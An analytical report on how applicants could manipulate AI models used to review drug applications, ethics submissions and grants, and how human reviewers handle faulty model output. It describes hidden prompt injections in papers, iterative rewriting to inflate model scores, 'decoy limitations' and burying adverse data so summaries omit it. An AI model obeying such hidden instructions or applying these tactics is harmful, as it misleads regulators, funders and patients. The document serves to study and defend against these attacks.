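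Drug reviewers also want a different output from the one most tests examined. Nearly all the tests measured a review's score or general tone, but the harm in the heart drug case comes from one missing fact. The closest evidence is that GPT-5-mini cut its list of weaknesses to one in 30% of cases. Li and colleagues also counted the negative points in each review. With GPT-5.4, the count fell for about a third of the low-scored papers, although the score rose for fewer than a tenth. Some of those drops would probably have happened in a second run without hidden text. But if the hidden text caused some of them, a test that measures only scores would miss the kind of damage that matters most to a regulator.

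Applicants to regulators, ethics committees and funders give their names, and the agency keeps the file, so anyone who later extracts the text will find a hidden instruction and know who submitted it. That should deter some applicants. But the researchers who hid instructions in arXiv papers also gave their names, and their papers were public. Either they did not expect anyone to look or they did not think they were doing anything serious.

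Researchers who hid prompts in their papers faced light penalties. Most conferences forbid hidden prompts and reject a paper without review if they find one, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). The ICLR conference went further for 2026 and classified the practice as research misconduct. Lin prefers to call it a questionable research practice, partly because the US government's definition of misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and a hidden instruction does not clearly fit any of them. A grant seeker might therefore escape a finding of misconduct. A drug company has far more to lose, because a regulator that discovered the trick would have reason to doubt everything else the company had submitted. The company also stands to gain far more than the acceptance of a paper.

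Deterrence works only on people who know the hidden text is there. Any contributor to a drug application, such as a contractor, trial site or consultant, could add a hidden line without telling the company. An applicant might also attach a published article whose authors had hidden an instruction for their own peer reviewers. An instruction to be positive about "the paper" could then affect a model's summary of the drug, although nobody at the company intended it. Lin found no such text in published, peer-reviewed articles in July 2025, so this was at most rare at the time.

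An applicant also cannot test hidden instructions on a regulator's private system. Collu and colleagues needed many attempts to find formatting that worked on Gemini and Claude, and they could try as often as the services allowed. Someone who wants to mislead Elsa can practise on a public version of Gemini, but would not know how the FDA extracts text or what else is in the prompt. Testing may be easier for grant seekers and investigators if the reviewer is likely to use a public chatbot.

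The real cases that Lin describes involve preprints, résumés and personal web pages. None involves a drug application, an ethics submission or a grant proposal, and the hidden text in the 52 grant proposals was added by the researchers who ran the test. This is weak evidence about how often applicants have hidden instructions in their documents. Lin could find the 18 papers because their authors had posted them on a public server, whereas regulators, committees and most funders keep applications confidential. A successful instruction would produce a favourable summary and prompt no complaint, and only the bodies that hold the files could search for it.

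## Visible text written to sway the model

An applicant who sways the model with ordinary visible prose usually breaks no rule and leaves no hidden instruction that someone could find by extracting the file's text. Most of the measurements again come from reviews of scientific papers. One experiment altered real grant proposals, and one study analysed real applications to NIH and NSF, but none of this research used drug applications or study protocols.

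### Wording tuned to what a model rewards

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a program that revises a paper to get better reviews from an AI model without changing the science. The program could rewrite the abstract, the discussion and the account of earlier work, but not the data, figures, equations or results. In each round it collected several reviews from the model, listed the recurring complaints, edited the paper to address them and requested new reviews. It kept an edit only if the reviews improved, and it ran for at most eight rounds.

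On more than 500 unpublished machine-learning papers, this raised the scores of three models by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75% of papers gained at least a point. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 5.12 to 6.03. In Zhu and colleagues' test, a hidden prompt like those on arXiv raised the same model's scores by about a third of a point, though with different papers and a different review prompt. Luck may explain part of the gain, because a program that keeps the best-scoring version will sometimes keep one that happened to get generous reviews.

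Polishing the prose helped little. Rounds that included local polishing produced a new best version 28% of the time, compared with 31% for all rounds. Rounds that recast the paper's relation to earlier work succeeded 49% of the time. Deleting the authors' modest remarks about their own work also helped. *Prestige over merit* (2025) mentions earlier research that found models biased against honest disclosure of limitations. Regulators and ethics committees depend on such disclosure, so a model that penalised it would encourage applicants to withhold it.

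The program was better at increasing praise than at removing criticism. The reviews described the paper's strengths more favourably in 86% of rounds, but they described its weaknesses as more severe in 32%. Sometimes the overall score rose even though the criticism had become harsher. A funder that looked only at the score would miss the harsher criticism, but a reviewer who read the model's comments could still find it.

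An applicant may be able to raise a score by revising only the abstract. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) raised scores by paraphrasing abstracts. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then compared three kinds of rewritten abstract: a paraphrase with the same meaning, a new abstract written from a summary of the paper, and one that exaggerated the contribution. Optimising an abstract took about five minutes and cost $1.

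At least one of three approaches produced a statistically significant score increase for about 38% of 80 rejected conference papers. Gemini 3 Flash raised its scores for those papers by an average of 1.31 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini by 0.88. If the other papers' scores did not change, the average gain across all 80 would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points. With three attempts per paper, chance alone could produce a significant increase for up to about 15% of papers.

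The method did worse on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, where the researchers tried only the new abstracts. It succeeded on four with Gemini and on one with GPT-5.4 Mini, the number expected by chance. These papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the model read. The wording of one summary should matter even less in a drug application of thousands of pages, unless the software gives the model little besides that summary.

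When the new abstracts worked, the models' ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than their ratings for presentation. Repeated reviews of the same paper also tended to agree more closely. A funder that ran the model several times as a check could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for a reliable result.

Models may also respond to prestige. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) summarises studies in which they favoured elite institutions and well-known authors, although the effect of affiliation was sometimes small. Applicants cannot easily change their institution, but they can name a famous partner in the first paragraph. La Caixa removes names and institutions before its models read a proposal, but many funders' applications identify the team. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* cites Sandström and Thelwall's Swedish study for biases linked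 to length, framing and institution, but does not give their size.

### Whether models prefer model-written text

In the test on physics proposals, Claude and ChatGPT scored AI-written proposals almost a point higher than human-written ones. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for a similar preference in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written.

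At one of the conferences, reviewers who had used a model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The apparent favouritism toward model-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers controlled for paper quality. Reviewers who had used a model were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and more of the model-assisted papers were weak. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5-mini overrated weaker papers, while its ratings of strong papers were closer to human ratings.

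*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports evidence that model reviewers have a real preference for model-written papers. Human judges compared the 15 pairs of human-written and model-written papers with the largest differences in model scores. They preferred the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the model-written one in 33%. Fifteen extreme pairs are too few to estimate how often human and model reviewers disagree in this way.

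The results are compatible, because the reviewers in the conference data were people with some AI help, while in the other two tests models reviewed alone. A preference for AI-written text is therefore a bigger concern for a funder that sorts applications by a model's score than for one whose reviewers use a model to help with their reports.

### Emphasis that a summary repeats

One of the papers that Yang and colleagues revised had tested its method on only two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave it 3 out of 10 and listed the two datasets as a weakness. The revised version added no new experiments but called the datasets "complementary data regimes". The next review used the same phrase to describe a strength, and the score rose to 6.

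The revised paper also listed some limitations of its own. Three of the six original criticisms disappeared from the review, and the other three became milder. The two new criticisms matched the limitations listed in the paper, which Yang and colleagues call "decoy limitations".

A drug company could do something similar without writing a false sentence. In the heart drug case, the study report might devote two pages to headaches and how to manage them, and leave the nine abnormal liver tests in a table without comment. A model asked for the main safety concerns could then list headaches and omit the liver tests, and a reviewer who sees one concern in the summary has less reason to suspect that another is missing. The consent form in the migraine example had a similar effect, perhaps by accident. The heart drug scenario extends one worked example from machine learning to a different kind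 of document, so it shows a possible mechanism but not how often it would succeed.

The ERC bans substituting summaries for proposals because it considers understanding a proposal part of evaluating it. Selective emphasis is a further, practical reason for the ban.

### What models missed in altered grant proposals

Selective emphasis works only if the reader fails to notice what is missing or weak. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models detect such flaws. The study used six real proposals that one computer science department had submitted to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI. The researchers devised 42 alterations, each meant to introduce one defect, such as an inflated budget, an impossible timetable or a missing member of staff.

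The proposals were confidential, so the researchers used a small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, on computers without outside access. They tried three arrangements. In the simplest, the model reviewed the whole proposal at once, often with more than 30,000 tokens of input. In the second, it reviewed groups of related sections separately. The third, a "council", used the most computation. The model reviewed the proposal in five roles, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, then ranked and combined the reviews.

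Three other language models received a record of each alteration and decided by majority vote whether the review had criticised it or an obvious consequence of it. On a sample of 50 cases, two of the models matched a person's judgments every time, and the third matched them less often.

The reviews caught 21% of the defects. The table gives detection rates calculated from the published counts, with half credit for partial detection.

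| Defect | Whole proposal at once | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the funding call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Expected impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Skills of the team | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity and evidence | 1% | 15% | 3% |

The high rate for fit needs some caution because the researchers created these defects by altering the funding call and leaving the proposal as it was. The model had probably seen many such calls in training, so the changes may have stood out. At the other extreme, the reviews never flagged an unexplained acronym. Thorne and colleagues think the model works out the likely meaning from context and does not report the gap. Filling in the meaning helps a reader who wants an explanation, but it is a fault in a reviewer, who should notice that the applicant has not given one.

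Scores were also unstable. Differences between versions of the proposals accounted for only 14% of the variation in scores when the model read the whole proposal at once, 11% with the council, and 50% with the section-by-section method.

The researchers also compared the model's comments on two unaltered proposals with those of the original expert reviewers. People judged most of the model's comments valid, but they focused on compliance, such as data governance, while the experts focused more on the project as a whole. An applicant could satisfy many of the compliance comments by adding a paragraph on data protection, without improving the research.

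The study tested one small model on six proposals from one department, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about current systems. A better model would probably catch more of the alterations. The study did not have people review the altered proposals, so the 21% cannot be compared with a human detection rate. Thorne and colleagues treat their rates as upper limits because some of the alterations were cruder than applicants' real mistakes. An applicant trying to hide a defect would also take more care than researchers who planted one to be found.

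### Invented references and data

A model that reads just the submitted file can check a citation only against what it learned in training. A submission can cite an invented study with a plausible title and authors, or cite a real study for a claim it does not support.

The exaggerated abstracts in Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment are a mild form of visible text written to sway the model. The model had the whole paper and could have compared the abstract with it, but the exaggeration still raised some scores. It worked especially often on AI-written papers that the model had first rejected. But new abstracts that stayed faithful to the paper succeeded more often overall, so an author had little to gain from exaggerating.

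The reviews also did not flag random abbreviations that the researchers had inserted into the grant proposals. A model might miss an invented method or dataset in the same way, although the study did not test that.

Some false references will be accidents. An applicant's writing assistant can invent a citation, as the FDA's Elsa did, and the reviewer's model can repeat it. A person can search for a study to find out whether it exists, but the ERC's confidentiality rules prohibit reviewers from pasting even a proposal's bibliography into an outside AI search tool. Invented data are harder to detect, especially for grant reviewers, who do not usually see the raw data.

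### Applications in bulk

Language models also make it easier to write more applications. The number of competitive applications that UKRI assesses has nearly doubled since 2017, and the share that win funding has fallen from 36% to 19%, according to figures that Thorne and colleagues cite. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, describes AI as one cause of the pressure and tighter research finances as another. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* describes a study by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who write that nobody can yet pinpoint how far AI has changed the volume or quality of applications. They expect that, if the trend continues, funders will face huge numbers of good proposals and choose between them largely arbitrarily.

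Applicants could exploit a model's unstable scores by sending a batch of applications, though these figures do not show that anyone has done so. In the altered-proposal study, the whole-proposal scores for one version had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on a six-point scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three scores for the same proposal would be, on average, about three-quarters of a point above the mean. Submitting slightly different versions under colleagues' names could have a similar effect.

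Funders can restrict this by limiting applications per person, as NIH does. The *Call for Proposals* (2026) from CRANE, the British cybersecurity network whose AI triage discarded half the applications it received, allowed each member to lead only one proposal. Such a limit stops one person from flooding a call, but it cannot stop many people from each sending a proposal they would not have written without a model.

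### AI-assisted proposals at NIH and NSF

In February 2026 *Nature* reported that AI-assisted NIH proposals won funding more often but were less novel. The underlying study, *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 4,100 NIH and 1,600 NSF submissions from two large US universities, including rejected ones, as well as 131,000 public awards.

Researchers estimated how much of each grant abstract a model had written by comparing its vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021 and of GPT-3.5 rewrites of those abstracts. They then compared proposals by the same investigator to remove lasting differences in ability and style between people. An increase in AI involvement from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the chance of NIH funding. They found no significant link at NSF.

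Awards with more AI involvement also tended to propose ideas closer to what the agency had funded the year before. The same increase in AI involvement corresponded to a drop of about four places out of 100 in a ranking by distinctiveness for NIH awards, and about five for NSF awards. The AI's writing style does not seem to explain this, because having a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed their distinctiveness.

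The study cannot show that AI use caused either result. Investigators may use models more for safe, incremental projects, which might win funding more often and be less novel however they are written. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility and call their findings correlations. The NIH result is also weak evidence about AI reviewers because panels of people made the funding decisions, so if AI assistance helped, it mostly helped applicants persuade people.

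### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Applicants wrote to impress reviewers long before they had language models. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng et al., 2024) cites research showing that funded NIH proposals contained about 6,000 promotional words per million in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020.

Yang and colleagues argue that an AI reviewer's scores should not rise systematically when only the presentation changes. This is a sensible test for a model but would be too strict a rule for applicants, because a clearer explanation can reveal merit that a muddled draft hid. Li, Zhang and colleagues define the problem more narrowly, as an edit that raises the model's score but would not change experts' judgment of the work. By that definition, an abstract is ordinary persuasion if it also gives experts good reason to think better of the project.

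The narrower definition misses text that misleads both people and models. If the heart drug's report buries the liver tests, a person who reads only the company's summary will be as misinformed as one who reads only the model's summary. For drug and ethics review, a better test is whether the text leaves a reader with a false belief about something that matters to the decision. Tuning that passes this test can still be unfair to competing grant applicants.

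An applicant's intent will rarely be enough to decide whether a text is manipulative. An honest applicant who asks a chatbot to criticise a draft, fixes the problems and asks again is doing by hand roughly what Yang and colleagues' program did. Some universities offer investigators tools for this purpose.

### Secret or published scoring criteria

A funder can make it harder for applicants to tune their proposals to its model by keeping the model and detailed scoring criteria secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* argues that applicants who know the criteria will write for the model at the expense of scientific merit. It calls this a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. It proposes hiding the details from applicants but letting an independent auditor verify which model and criteria the funder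 used.

The objection is that applicants cannot contest a mistake they cannot see. CRANE agreed to redo its whole review after academics criticised the AI triage, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). To object, the academics had to know that a model had made the cut, but they did not need to know how it scored each proposal. Knowing that a model was used depends on a record of its use. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026) concerns outside experts who use AI to assess projects for EU funds.

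NIH faces a similar dispute over human scores, because it has proposed reporting results in broad categories instead. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, objects that applicants labeled "Competitive", a category covering the 26th to 50th percentiles, could not tell whether they had narrowly missed funding or needed to redesign the project. A detailed score from a model would help honest applicants judge this, but it would also help others adjust their next version to sway the model.

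The experiments on papers suggest that keeping the reviewing model and its instructions secret gives only partial protection. Yang and colleagues' program raised scores without access to the reviewer's internal instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues' abstracts also worked on models and prompts they weren't optimised for, though less often. Repeated feedback seems to matter more. On a subset of papers, a single rewrite after one round of reviews raised the two Claude models' scores by 0.25 and 0.33 points, while the full program raised them by 1.02 and 1.53.

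A funder could therefore publish its criteria and give applicants reasons after the decision, while limiting how often they can score drafts with its model. Applicants could still practise on a public model, but they would learn less about the funder's model.

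## How human reviewers treat the model's output

When people make the final decision, text that sways a model can affect that decision only if they accept the model's output. The FDA, la Caixa and ARPA-H all rely on human experts to catch a model's mistakes. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

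No trial appears to have given faulty model output to drug reviewers or ethics committee members. The closest evidence comes from trials with physicians judging medical cases and from researchers reviewing papers for machine-learning conferences. Physicians also review drug applications at the FDA, but an application can run to thousands of pages, whereas the cases in the trials were short.

### False statements, omissions and welcome advice

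A reviewer may accept a false claim in the model's output, such as an invented study, or miss a fact that the model left out, such as the nine patients in the heart drug case. Research on aviation and monitoring tasks has found that automation leads people to make both mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. A reviewer can at least look up a false statement, but to catch an omission they have to expect the missing fact or go back to the source. People ask for a summary to avoid reading the whole source.

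Omissions may also be the more common error. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in model-written clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 written comments on AI summaries of patients' records. They liked the summaries overall, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations, and their reports cover only the gaps they noticed.

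It is not clear that people are worse at catching omissions than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed text with planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the false statements. The paper also cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Reviewers of a drug application would probably find a smaller share, because they would have far more source text to compare with the summary.

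A third behaviour, selective adherence, is following advice that fits what one already believes and discounting advice that doesn't. It can look like automation bias. In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuitive judgment, and adding explanations did not affect their trust.

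Because of selective adherence, an applicant gains more from errors that match what reviewers already believe. A reviewer who suspects that the heart drug harms the liver may distrust a falsely reassuring summary and check the table. A reviewer who knows that similar drugs have been safe will find the same summary plausible and see no reason to check it. An experiment can distinguish selective adherence from automation bias only if it records what people think before they see the advice.

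### Physicians given wrong advice

In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

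About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI advice, so the gap between physicians given wrong suggestions and those given correct ones combines two effects. Some physicians may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the wrong suggestion, which is automation bias. Others may not have known the answer and missed out on the correct suggestion that the comparison group received.

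*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Radiologists assign each mammogram to one of a few categories, so the task is more like sorting ethics applications by risk than reading a summary.

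In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. The researchers recorded each answer before showing the physician the model's answer, which came with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physician then judged whether those sources supported the model's answer and could revise their own. The researchers used mistakes the model made by itself rather than planting errors.

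The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of them improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The next table covers the cases where only the physician or only the model was right at first.

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
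| Model wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were good at rejecting wrong answers that the sources did not seem to support. When a source did seem to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. But an applicant could exploit this tendency, because a reviewer's model will often cite the applicant's own file.

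Other experiments found much less deference. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the same pathologists worked with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12 of those 120. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A reviewer with that tendency might dismiss a model's accurate warning about a consent form.

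The kind of participant and task explains some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Studies that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. This is encouraging for expert review, although the radiologists in the mammogram study were also experts doing a familiar task.

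These experiments all concerned wrong advice, and none measured how often people overlook a fact that is in a long application but missing from its summary, which is the error in the heart drug case.

### What happened at two machine-learning conferences

The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used a model where the rules forbade it. The instructions told any model given the paper to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrases appeared in about 800 of roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, or around 1.5%. The same test flagged around 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews by people who were allowed to use models for some tasks.

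These reviews are the most direct evidence that hidden text can get past a human reviewer in practice. In each flagged case under the ban, the hidden text had changed what a model wrote, and a person had submitted the result. But the phrases were harmless, so a reviewer could easily have overlooked them or seen no reason to remove them. An unjustified recommendation to accept the paper would be more noticeable. The number of reviewers who saw the phrases and deleted them is unknown.

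Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at the same conference. They assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that let reviewers use models to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge papers. Papers averaged 3.31 out of 6 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. In the comparison between papers, reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy.

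The policies differed less in practice than in their wording. In a survey after the review process had ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported using one in a way it prohibited. Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or uncertainty about the limits. Among reviewers who used a model, 83.7% said they had read and checked its output very or extremely carefully. The survey could not verify this, and it excluded people whom the organisers had caught breaking the ban. The experiment is evidence that permitting limited help did not shift scores in general, but it did not test whether reviewers resist a model that an author has manipulated.

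At ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, reviewers got AI help only after they had written a review. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the reviews for AI feedback. A system of five language models generated the feedback from the paper and the review. The feedback, which reviewers were free to ignore, included requests to make vague comments more specific, passages that might answer the reviewers' questions, and objections to unprofessional remarks.

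Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the comparison group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs, but Thakkar and colleagues had chosen pairs in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. The feedback had no significant effect on scores or acceptance. Reviewers adopted only 17.7% of all suggestions, so they were not accepting the feedback wholesale. It is unclear whether they would have recognised bad suggestions, because Thakkar and colleagues did not plant any.

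An applicant could also try to influence feedback of this kind. If a reviewer objects that a trial was too short, text in the application could lead the model to reply that page 40 already answers the objection. The ICLR system required an exact quotation before it corrected a misunderstanding, and it rarely made such corrections. Requiring a quotation guards well against passages the model invents, but less well against misleading passages the applicant wrote.

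Human reviewers also miss errors when they work without AI, and a fair comparison has to include those errors. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. A ban on models would therefore leave many errors in place.

### How many errors survive

For any group of applications, the share with a surviving error is:

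errors that survive = share of cases the model gets wrong × share of those errors that the reviewer misses

The second share covers only cases in which the model was wrong. A reviewer's general accuracy cannot replace it, because most outputs are right and agreeing with those takes no skill. In the lung pathology trial, the model was wrong in 2.3% of observations, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the error in 10% of those, or about 0.2% of all observations.

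The numbers in this example are invented. A funder receives 1,000 applications, and 950 of the applicants are not trying to mislead anyone. The model makes an important error on 4% of their applications, or 38, and reviewers miss half of these errors. The other 50 applicants have written their applications to mislead the model. They succeed in 40% of cases, and reviewers miss 90% of the resulting errors.

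| | Ordinary applications | Applications written to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applications | 950 | 50 |
| Share the model gets wrong | 4% | 40% |
| Share of those errors that reviewers miss | 50% | 90% |
| Errors that survive | 19 | 18 |

The misleading files make up 5% of applications but cause almost half of the surviving errors. If the funder had tested its process only on ordinary files, it would have expected about 20 surviving errors in 1,000 applications instead of 37.

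An applicant can raise the first share by practising on a public model or hiding an instruction in the application. In the tests on conference papers, one short hidden instruction raised between 0.4% and 63% of the lower-scored papers to a high score, depending on the model. The 40% in the example is therefore possible with a model that is easily manipulated but far too high for a resistant one.

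The second share depends on which error the applicant chooses. Accidental errors by models include invented studies and wrong names, which a reviewer may recognise. An applicant can instead get the model to omit a table and repeat a reassurance that most reviewers already expect. The applicant can also supply a passage for the model to cite and leave the contrary evidence somewhere that takes an hour to find. Each choice exploits a weakness found in the experiments, although no trial has combined them.

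Better checking of ordinary errors may do little to catch the errors in misleading files. Suppose that reviewers begin to look up every cited study and so miss only a quarter of the errors in ordinary files, or between nine and ten instead of 19. If the misleading files contain omissions but no invented studies, reviewers still miss all 18 errors in those files, which now make up about two-thirds of all missed errors.

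A second reviewer may also help less than expected. If two people each miss half of the errors for unrelated reasons, a quarter will get past both. If they both rely on the same summary, they may miss mostly the same errors, and the second reviewer will then catch almost nothing that the first missed.

### Experience and loss of skill

Reviewers could miss more errors over time if they do less of the reading themselves. Athni calls this "regulatory deskilling" and warns that FDA reviewers may lose the ability to notice errors independently as they leave synthesis and analysis to AI, but gives no measurements.

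The best-known measured case of skill loss comes from medicine. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that researchers have documented a loss of proficiency among endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy. Finding a polyp that nobody has pointed out resembles finding an omitted safety problem in that both require a person to search without a prompt. But colonoscopy is also a visual and manual skill, so the size of any loss there would not predict the loss among people who read documents.

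In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists still rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion, more than twice the share among inexperienced ones. The experiment compared different people at one time, so it did not measure whether anyone lost skill. But if review experience protects people in the same way, an agency that has lost many of its veterans will catch fewer of the model's errors, even if the remaining reviewers are as skilled as before.

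People may not notice when AI makes their work worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that it had changed their answers but apparently not whether it had improved them. Asking reviewers whether a model helps them is therefore a poor way to monitor their skills.

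Each year, an agency could have reviewers assess a few old applications without the model and compare their findings with the known problems. This would measure the reviewers' skill directly and give them practice.

### Changes to how reviewers work

A reviewer could form a judgment before seeing the model's output. Physicians in a study by Chanda and colleagues did this and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. The study had no group that saw the model's answer first, so answering before seeing it may still have helped somewhat. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

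Reading the whole file first is realistic for a grant proposal or a study protocol, but it takes up most of the time a summary would save. In drug review, it would be more practical for reviewers to list the topics a summary should cover before they open it, such as deaths, withdrawals from treatment, and effects on the heart and liver. If the summary of the heart drug left out the liver, the reviewer would notice the gap. This suggestion follows from the reason omissions are hard to see, but none of the trials tested it.

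Links to source passages are a common safeguard, and Walsh cited them as Elsa's protection against hallucination. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that links help when the source clearly fails to support the answer but may do harm when it only seems to support it. Similarly, according to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not stop biased AI recommendations from making clinicians less accurate.

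To catch omissions, the reviewer needs a list of what is in the source but missing from the summary. *OmitEHR* (Bridget Lin, 2026) describes a program that learned from clinicians' old summaries which sentences in a patient's notes they tend to include. It then lists sentences that seem important but that an AI summary does not cover, for $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. A regulator could try the same approach with reviews its staff wrote before they had language models. The list might still miss an unusual safety problem, because the program learns what reviewers normally mention.

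Asking a second model whether a summary is complete works badly. *One note in three* (2026) reports that models tested on clinical notes scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing, where 0.5 is chance. A better method had a model list the facts in the source, then look for each one in the note. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A reviewer who assumed that an unflagged note was complete would often be wrong.

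Supervisors could also plant errors in summaries of finished applications and count how many the reviewers catch. The trials used planted errors to measure deference and did not test whether the practice makes reviewers more careful afterwards. Measuring with planted errors takes much less work than finding natural ones. If reviewers miss about half of 50 planted omissions, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way. Collecting 50 natural omissions at the hypothetical 4% rate would require comparing about 1,250 summaries with their sources. The planted errors should include the misleading emphasis that an applicant would choose as well as obvious fabrications.

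Training is the easiest remedy for agencies to adopt, and the health department named it among Elsa's safeguards. Every physician in the trial in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output, yet faulty suggestions still lowered their scores. The course was therefore not a sufficient safeguard, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that AI assistance helps physicians more when they also receive AI training.

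None of these measures will work if reviewers have no time to check the model's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify. This evidence supports giving reviewers hours for checking that managers do not fill with more files, but no trial has varied the time that drug, ethics or grant reviewers receive.

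Human checking has worked in clinical settings. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note. A clinician who was at the appointment already knows much of what the note should contain. An FDA reviewer who starts with a summary has no such knowledge to check it against, so will need longer.

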